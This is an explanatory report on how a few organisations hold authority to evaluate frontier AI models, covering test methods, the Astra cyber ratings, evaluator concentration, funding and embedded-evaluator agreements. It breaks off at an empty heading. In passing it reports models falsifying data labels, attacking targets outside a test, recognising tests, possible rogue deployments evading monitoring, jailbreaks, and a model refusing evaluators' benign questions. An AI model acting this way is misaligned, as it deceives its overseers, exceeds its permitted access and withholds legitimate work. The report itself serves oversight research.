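# Concentration of authority to evaluate frontier AI models in a few organisations

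## What evaluators of frontier AI do and where their authority comes from

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop them test each new model for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control. A few outside organisations also test them. The results inform decisions about when to release a model and what safeguards to add. An evaluator is any organisation that does this testing or reviews a developer's claims about risk.

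Evaluation authority is the power to produce the finding that a decision about a model is based on. If a few evaluators do most of the reviews in one field of risk, their methods and mistakes affect most of the models in that field. Older institutions have a similar problem. Judges, credit rating agencies, auditors and bank supervisors all review cases, and some of them can be chosen by the parties they review. Researchers have measured how much the result depends on the reviewer.

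### From a test to a decision

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to bring out its abilities. Training and filters hold some abilities back in ordinary use, so evaluators often test with the safeguards switched off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes its techniques in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated question sets take a few days, with other AI models grading the answers against experts' marking schemes. In agent tasks, the model gets software tools and works through a long job by itself. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. Red teaming and uplift studies can take weeks, so AISI's pilot scheme starts with the quicker tests and moves to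 the slower ones if something worrying turns up. All of these methods can only establish a minimum for a model's abilities, since a better prompt or better tools might draw out more.

The developer reports its results in a system card, a document it publishes alongside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including the training data, the model's refusals of harmful requests, its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them. It also summarises outside evaluators' findings.

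The biology tests in that card show how an evaluator turns a raw score into a finding. One consists of 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, which OpenAI took from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk. Human virologists averaged 22 per cent. OpenAI set its threshold at 31 per cent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the model scored 56 per cent. On another test, of hands-on laboratory knowledge, the threshold was 80 per cent, and the model declined to answer many of the questions. It scored 63 per cent if refusals count as misses and 90 per cent if they count as successes. OpenAI counted them as successes as a precaution, because a model trained to refuse may have more ability than its answers reveal. The model therefore passed the threshold on three of four tests, but a different evaluator could have counted the same refusals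 as misses and reported two.

The finding then contributes to a risk rating. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier developers have tied their own deployment decisions to internal capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, and each level calls for stronger safeguards than the one below. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough for launch.

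### The Astra models

OpenAI's Astra models went through all of these steps in 2026, though not in the usual order. The public sequence began on 7 August, when OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had concluded the night before, from its own evaluations and expert assessments, that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet new security requirements. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing.

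By 1 September OpenAI was no longer in doubt, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced a Critical rating, the first the company had given any model. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

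The outside evidence at that point was mixed. Irregular, a security company OpenAI had brought in, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records no success by either model on challenges of the top grade. OpenAI's own specialists had watched the model break through hardened software in a laboratory, and the company adopted the stricter reading of the evidence.

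AISI tested a pre-release version of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November and launched the model with a Critical rating. AISI did not make its findings public until 1 December.

The test was a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute's earlier networks had weaker defences and a route in planted by the designers, whereas this one had no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

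AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the product the public uses. A set-up error also gave the models extra starting access. The test bears mainly on one of OpenAI's two conditions, the novel attack on a hardened target, because a single simulated network is weak evidence about many real critical systems.

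AISI published its finding three months after OpenAI first rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, and two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. Whatever the two organisations discussed in private, the published finding corroborated OpenAI's existing rating but did not control it. The corroboration is still valuable because AISI built its own test and had no product to sell.

### Formal authority and authority in practice

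OpenAI made every decision in this sequence. It set the thresholds, gave the ratings, judged the safeguards sufficient and chose the launch date. The evaluators had authority in practice, which means that the developer decides but relies on their findings. Evaluators have formal authority when a law or licence gives their findings force, for example by barring a developer from releasing a model until a designated body has passed it.

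Most authority to evaluate AI exists in practice rather than in law. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. AISI belongs to a government department, but it is a research organisation, and it judged the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, as Dave and colleagues mention, but this duty does not by itself make an outside evaluator's findings binding.

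Authority in practice can still change what a developer does. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example from the launch of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. A malicious user might retrain such a model for biological or cyber harm. Outside reviewers examined OpenAI's method for estimating the worst case and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of these and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. Nothing compelled it to do so, and a company under more commercial pressure could stop. Evaluators would find it harder to influence a developer that wanted a lower rating than their evidence supported. The Astra case does not test this, because the developer's rating was at least as severe as anything the outside evaluators had found.

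To make the authority formal, a legislature would have to require a finding from an approved evaluator and set a consequence for releasing a model without one. Someone would also have to approve the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. Governments can also take the milder step of writing audit requirements into their own purchasing rules, which would give findings force only over sales to government.

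Formal authority would also make an evaluator's mistakes more consequential. In September, Irregular did not see a fully hardened target compromised. If a rule had made that outside cyber finding decisive, it could have supported a lower rating than the one OpenAI gave. A developer that only relies on a finding can choose a more cautious rating, but it might have less reason to do so if the finding were binding.

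### Three things that "concentration" can mean

People who worry that a few organisations hold this authority may have any of three facts in mind, and each needs a different response.

Few competent evaluators exist because the work takes rare expertise, steady funding and enough security to handle an unreleased model, and the tests are expensive. AISI's simulated network took five months and required a partner from the security industry and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. More money and training would ease the shortage.

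Another is evaluator concentration proper, the degree to which a few evaluators do most of the reviews. It is meaningful only within a single field of risk. The GPT-6 Astra card contains results from four outside evaluators (SecureBio, Irregular, AISI and Apollo Research), but its section on outside evaluation of biological capabilities has only SecureBio's results, and the corresponding cyber section has only Irregular's. A count of reviews can also understate an evaluator's influence. SecureBio supplied the virology questions for OpenAI's in-house test, so any flaw in those questions would affect both OpenAI's finding and the outside one.

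The developer commonly decides which evaluator to invite. OpenAI describes its outside assessments as invitations and says it wants to support a diverse group of qualified assessors. A developer could use this freedom to choose for evaluator shopping, which means seeking out a reviewer who is likely to be favourable.

Scarcity of evaluators, concentration of authority and developers' freedom to choose their evaluator can each occur without the others. If a government required one public institute to test every model, concentration would be total and developers would have no choice. If twenty competent evaluators shared the work evenly and each developer hired whichever it liked, scarcity and concentration would both be gone, but developers could shop for an evaluator more easily than ever. Adding evaluators, the most common proposal, could therefore make the problem of choice worse unless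 the rule for assigning them also changed.

### Courts as a comparison

Much of the best evidence on how reviewers differ comes from courts, because few other institutions let researchers separate the effect of the reviewer so clearly from differences in what is reviewed. A busy court decides thousands of similar cases, its records name the judge and the outcome, and its rule for assigning cases is often public. When a court assigns cases by lottery, each judge receives roughly the same mix, so a lasting difference in results must come from the judges.

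AI evaluators have far fewer cases to compare. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. If two evaluators had each reviewed 15 models, and about half of all models deserved an adverse finding, their rates of adverse findings would have to differ by about 36 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. For two judges with 1,000 cases each, the figure is about 4 points. Models also improve from month to month, so an evaluator that started later would look stricter even if it applied the same standards.

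The developer is usually the only party to a model evaluation besides the evaluator. The people a dangerous model might harm have no advocate there, so pressure on the evaluator comes mostly from the developer. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff and the defendant each have a reason to expose errors that favour the other, and the loser can often appeal. Model evaluation is more like auditing and credit rating in this respect, since the reviewed company typically pays the reviewer in those fields.

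Because the findings are technical, differences between evaluators are harder to interpret than differences between judges. When one judge grants more claims than another on comparable cases, leniency is a natural explanation. An evaluator that reports fewer dangerous abilities than its peers may be lenient, or it may be worse at drawing those abilities out, and the two problems call for different remedies. AI evaluation does have an advantage over the courts here, because several evaluators can test the same version of a model in the same week and compare their findings, whereas a trial happens once, before one judge or bench.

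## Which organisations review most frontier models

Two evaluators can check each other's findings only if both have tested the same model. How often that happens depends on how many outside evaluators exist and how they divide the work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, is the widest count. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and funders. Developers had done 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per card.

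The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' model cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study found significantly more concentration than chance would explain, although chance alone would produce some. For example, if ten evaluators each picked one of ten funders at random, three or four funders would typically not be picked.

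A short question set and a month of expert red teaming each count as one evaluation, so the 68 per cent figure is a poor guide to developers' share of the effort or of the influence on a release. Coverage also varies by subject, which an average over all subjects does not show. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) found that tests of general capability are widespread, while assessments of bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices are uneven.

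### Evaluators in each field of risk

The table lists outside evaluators and models they tested in 2025 and 2026, according to system cards, press reports and the evaluators themselves. Evaluators may have tested more models than the table shows, because not every test becomes public. METR is a non-profit that studies how well AI models can act on their own. Apollo Research specialises in deception by AI models.

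| Field of risk | Outside evaluator | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | SecureBio | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Cyberattack | Irregular | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Cyberattack | AISI | OpenAI: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 (safeguards), Opus 5 |
| Loss of control | METR | OpenAI: o1, GPT-4.5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5. Also internal models at four developers, and DeepSeek and Qwen models |
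| Loss of control and deception | Apollo Research | OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Loss of control and deception | AISI | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |

In biology, SecureBio wrote virology questions for OpenAI, measured GPT-6 Astra's dangerous abilities, and tested the safeguards meant to contain them. OpenAI reports that the safeguarded model refused 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

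Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself, but SecureBio strongly influences the results through the tests it writes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with stricter and looser safeguards. It describes three automated tests of how much the model helps with known biological weapons, all of which SecureBio made or helped to make. One of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, also appears in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that developers present their results on this test differently.

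Developers also decide how to interpret scores. OpenAI's threshold on the virology questions is 31 per cent, while Anthropic treats scores from 22.1 per cent, the experts' average, as notable. Current models score far above both figures (Mythos 5.1 got 58 per cent), but a weaker model that scored 25 per cent would have been notable by Anthropic's standard and below OpenAI's threshold.

Both developers use a test from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, to assess the risk of novel biological weapons. The model has to predict which variants of a virus's protein shell will package properly.

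At least two outside organisations regularly evaluate models for cyberattack capabilities. AISI tests models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's average pass rates on expert-level tasks in spring 2026 as 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. A real benefit of having one evaluator for several developers is that readers can compare these results directly, which they could not do if a different evaluator had tested each developer's models on its own tasks.

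AISI also tested Claude Opus 5 on simulated networks, according to Anthropic's July 2026 card. Anthropic added CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack tasks, to its own tests of that model, and Irregular later ran the same set on GPT-6 Astra. Both developers' models therefore undergo some of the same cyber tests, even when different people run them.

Testing of safeguards against misuse involves more organisations. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or other methods that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that within a few hours AISI found a jailbreak that worked on single cyber questions to Claude Fable 5, and extended it to multi-step attacks after about two days. Trajectory Labs, a smaller tester, took five days to get a working attack on the Firefox browser past an earlier version of the safeguards.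 Four private companies attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards for OpenAI, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The models and criteria differ, so these results cannot be used to rank the testers.

### METR and loss of control

METR has the largest published record of evaluating models for loss-of-control risks. It lists 11 model evaluation reports from 2025 and 2026. It worked with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic, on eight of them. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR could evaluate without the companies' involvement because anyone can download the models.

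METR has tested Anthropic's models, reviewed the company's argument that the risk is low, and looked for weaknesses in its monitoring. METR's *Updates* include five reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments between October 2025 and November 2026. METR staff have also been embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. One spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and another later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

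METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the clearest case of one evaluator covering many developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. METR ran a second exercise from August to October.

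A single team decided how to weigh the evidence for all four companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the team gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour and to benchmarks that measure models' tendency to misbehave. It relied more on real incidents and on cheating it observed in its own tasks. That seems reasonable, since models often recognise an artificial test, but another evaluator could have weighed the evidence differently. If each company had had a separate evaluator, a poor choice by one would have affected only that company's assessment.

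METR's list has no entry for GPT-6 Astra. AISI and Apollo did the outside tests of whether that model behaves as intended, with quite different results. Apollo gave the model a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI gave it difficult simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. A reader who saw only Apollo's low rate would not have known about the behaviour AISI found. Apollo regarded its low rates as weak evidence, partly because the model often remarked that it was being tested.

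Not every developer has had two evaluators for deception and scheming. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared developers' tests in July 2025 and found one developer whose only reported tests of this kind came from Apollo.

The United States also has a government evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and AISI both tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that both institutes' tests included LAB-Bench, Cybench and tasks written by METR.

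### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration in a market with the Herfindahl index, and the same measure works for evaluators. Take each evaluator's share of the reviews in a field, square it, and add up the squares:

$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

If three evaluators do 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the reviews, H is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. H would be 1 if one evaluator did all the reviews, and 1/n if n evaluators shared them equally. The inverse, 1/H, is therefore the number of evaluators with equal shares that would give the same concentration. Here it is about 2.6 rather than 3 because one evaluator does half the reviews.

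Public documents do not give a complete list of reviews in any field, but the OpenAI and Anthropic cards from September 2026 name the makers of each company's biology tests. The table covers the tests the companies used to judge whether a model could help someone produce a known biological weapon.

| Test | Used by | Outside makers |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | OpenAI | SecureBio |
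| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | OpenAI | FutureHouse |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | OpenAI | Gryphon Scientific |
| TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI | None (OpenAI built it from scientists' protocols) |
| Long-form virology tasks | Anthropic | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Anthropic | SecureBio, Center for AI Safety |
| DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion | Anthropic | SecureBio |

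Six of the seven tests have an outside maker, and SecureBio contributed to four of them. If SecureBio gets full credit for those four, it has a 67 per cent share, and FutureHouse and Gryphon have 17 per cent each. The Herfindahl index (H) is then 0.50, equivalent to two equal makers. If the makers of a joint test split the credit evenly, SecureBio's share falls to 47 per cent. FutureHouse and Gryphon still have 17 per cent each, the Center for AI Safety has 8 per cent, and Deloitte and Signature Science have about 6 per cent each. H is then 0.29, equivalent to 3.4 equal makers.

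Either figure is high for such an important field, but the sample is tiny, and the figures measure who wrote the tests, which the developers ran themselves. The card's section on GPT-6 Astra's biological capabilities lists SecureBio as the only outside reviewer, so H for outside reviews of that model's biological capabilities is 1.

### What the public record leaves out

The same calculation for loss of control would depend heavily on which documents one used. METR lists two model evaluations for 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's cards, METR also tested Claude Mythos 5 (June card) and Mythos 5.1 (September card), which doubles its count for the year. Apollo and AISI may have done unlisted work too, so METR's share could be higher or lower than its list implies.

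Some evaluators are not publicly named, including the four companies that attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards for OpenAI. If none of them is in the table above, the field is less concentrated than it looks. Governments can also test a model and give the results only to its developer. Outsiders cannot count these unpublished tests, which makes CAISI's share especially hard to estimate.

Even a published review can be incomplete. METR used a source it could not disclose in its assessment of Mythos 5.1. For its four-company report, METR let participants remove non-public information and marked a removal only when the information seemed highly relevant to the conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some supporting context was removed without a notice at each place. Participants could also have withdrawn without a public announcement, and a review that ended that way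 would not appear in any count.

The effect of an evaluator's findings is the hardest thing to establish. Anthropic says outside testers' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions, but a system card comes out after the launch decision, and readers cannot tell whether a different finding would have changed it. An evaluator that has done many reviews might have had less influence than one whose only review delayed a launch.

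### Why so few organisations do the work

One cause of this concentration is the expertise that evaluations require. SecureBio recruited 36 virologists just to measure how well humans do on its questions. Dyno's human baseline for one of its design tests comes from 57 people it has evaluated since 2018. A newcomer would need years to build something similar. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls for dedicated programmes to find and pay these experts, and suggests that current market rates may be too low given the social value of their work.

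Developers' reasons for using outside evaluators add to the concentration. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes some outside assessments as a way to get specialised tests or extra capacity during busy periods. A developer that wants a specialist in dangerous viruses will find very few, and it has little reason to hire a second one to repeat the work. Experience with one developer also helps an evaluator get the next job. OpenAI says its safeguard testers learn its policies and systems and refine their attacks over several launches.

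Evaluators also need strong security, because they may hold confidential information or have access to an unreleased model. METR (2026) disclosed two attempts to get into its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key for running public models. Later, attackers systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but a small new evaluator might not have had security consultants to investigate.

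Better technology could lower this barrier. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden while software works on it. The evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, supplied encrypted questions and Google supplied the encrypted model, so Google never saw the questions and the evaluator never saw the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. An evaluator that never holds the weights has much less to protect. But both tests looked for harmful content in ordinary answers, and a long hacking task, where a model uses tools for many hours, would be harder to run this way.

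The tests themselves are also getting more expensive. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, received a request for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that EquiStamp would be bidding against governments such as Russia's and North Korea's. Ten flaws could cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone tested a model. METR has made one part of the work cheaper by publicly releasing Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, which at least one government unit uses.

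Safeguards can also stop evaluators without a developer's cooperation from testing a model fully. When Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5, several independent organisations could not evaluate it fully because it refused some of their questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On ProgramBench, a programming test, it did this every time. An invited evaluator can get a version with the safeguards off. As safeguards get stricter, ordinary access therefore reveals less about a model's abilities, and the developer's choice of whom to invite matters more.

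### Who funds the evaluators

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and relies on donors. It uses free access and computing credits from developers, but METR's *Why donate?* states that it cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR was still seeking money for its work on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). By 14 August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

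Most evaluators work with much less. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month project to test AI manipulation for the European Union's AI Office. METR's commitments were about 355 times as large. The comparison is rough because METR's figure covers a whole organisation and Apart's covers a single project, but METR can clearly hire more people and buy more computing power than Apart's grant would support.

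The grant to Apart also makes private and public funding harder to separate, because a philanthropist is paying for work that a regulator needs. Open Philanthropy's grants had a similar effect when the British and American institutes used tests it had paid for. A count of only the organisations running the tests would list two governments without showing that some of their material had the same funder.

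Large grants can make an evaluator less dependent on developers, and without them METR would find it harder to refuse developers' payments. Grants can also increase concentration, because donors tend to support organisations that already have staff, access and a record of useful findings. *The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes public institutes with legal protection from the companies they evaluate. These institutes would give the field steadier funding, but concentration would rise if all the money went to one national institute.

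### Too many models for the evaluators

By July 2026, even the established evaluators were struggling to keep up. Some told Axios that they had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, and they reached its usage limit too quickly to run large tests in the time available. Computing costs were also rising, and testers had little power to demand more access because developers gave it voluntarily.

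The September system cards suggest that limited testing time remained a problem, though not equally for every evaluator. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, while Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. AISI ran short of time on GPT-6 Astra and could not complete its tests of how well people could monitor the model during long tasks. AISI measured some abilities that might help a model evade monitoring, but did not test whether GPT-6 Astra would evade it.

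More money would not fix this by itself. An evaluator with twice the staff could run more tests in parallel, but it would still face the same usage limit and launch date. And if several developers released models in the same week and there was only one main evaluator, either the developers would have to wait or the evaluator would have to test each model less.

Some evaluators want to stop tying their work to launch dates. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argues for testing during training because a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company before any release. METR's four-company exercise followed its own schedule and assessed each company's internal use of AI, so it did not have to fit into the last few days before a launch. But it required each company to share far more than a finished model, and METR had to study all four in the same month.

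## Who chooses, pays and limits the evaluators of AI models

The developer of a frontier AI model usually chooses which outside evaluator to invite. It also sets most of the terms of the testing, including what the evaluator can see, how long the testing can last, and how much of the result can become public.

METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 is a typical example of how evaluators work with developers. METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement, and most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR added a small number of its own tests. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and then approved the final version for the system card. METR could have refused to approve it, which gave it some protection. But readers of the card cannot tell whether an edit corrected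 a mistake or softened a finding.

### The move to embedded evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds to the case for testing models earlier. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch it. Many risks also depend on company procedures that a test of the model alone cannot check, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

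In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing this even if other developers did not. He cited the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

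Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed on 15 October. A team from METR had begun work inside the company. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the METR team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

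Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. An outside evaluator can examine the private material and give the public its evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants these evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. This is a reasonable solution, but it makes the choice of evaluator more important, because the public has to rely more on the judgement of someone Anthropic selected when more of the evidence stays private.

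OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a different task:

- Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
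- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's role is the least like an outside review. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a possible purchase is still an unusual connection between a company and its evaluator.

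### The agreements compared

Three of the agreements have fairly detailed public terms. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
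|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| What the developer may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
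| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

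Both developers selected the organisations. OpenAI also approves the individuals Transluce sends and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible because an embedded evaluator could leak valuable secrets. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about the conditions of its work, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce can therefore appeal above the managers whose work it is reviewing, but no one outside OpenAI's own structure makes the final decision.

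The developers also choose what the evaluators work on. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report these requests and OpenAI's answers, so a refusal would at least be visible.

The short agreements give developers another form of control. If OpenAI disliked an evaluator, it could let the pilot end and invite someone else. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating its next assignment with OpenAI while writing its findings about the company. Although Transluce receives no fee, it could lose access to the models, which matters a great deal to an organisation whose purpose is to study them.

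### Payment

METR works at both companies and takes no payment from either. Its donors include AISI, another evaluator, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Transluce is also unpaid at OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Accenture's staff will look for ways to make Anthropic's newest models misbehave, run alignment assessments and test safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share alone is about 14 times the $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months in 2026, although not all of Anthropic's money has to go to evaluation.

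Accenture is also a customer of Anthropic and the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would rule out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. An unfavourable finding could put its evaluation work at risk and embarrass Accenture as a customer that has built part of its business around the same models.

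When Anthropic announced the agreement, it argued that the money for its evaluator should come from a pooled fund or from government, and said it was paying directly because neither source existed yet. Anthropic thus presents direct payment as a stopgap, but the arrangement still creates a conflict of interest.

An evaluator that refuses fees has to find donors, and the developer can still restrict the free computing it gives the evaluator. But METR and Transluce would not lose revenue from a developer that disliked their findings, whereas Accenture would.

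### Access and redaction

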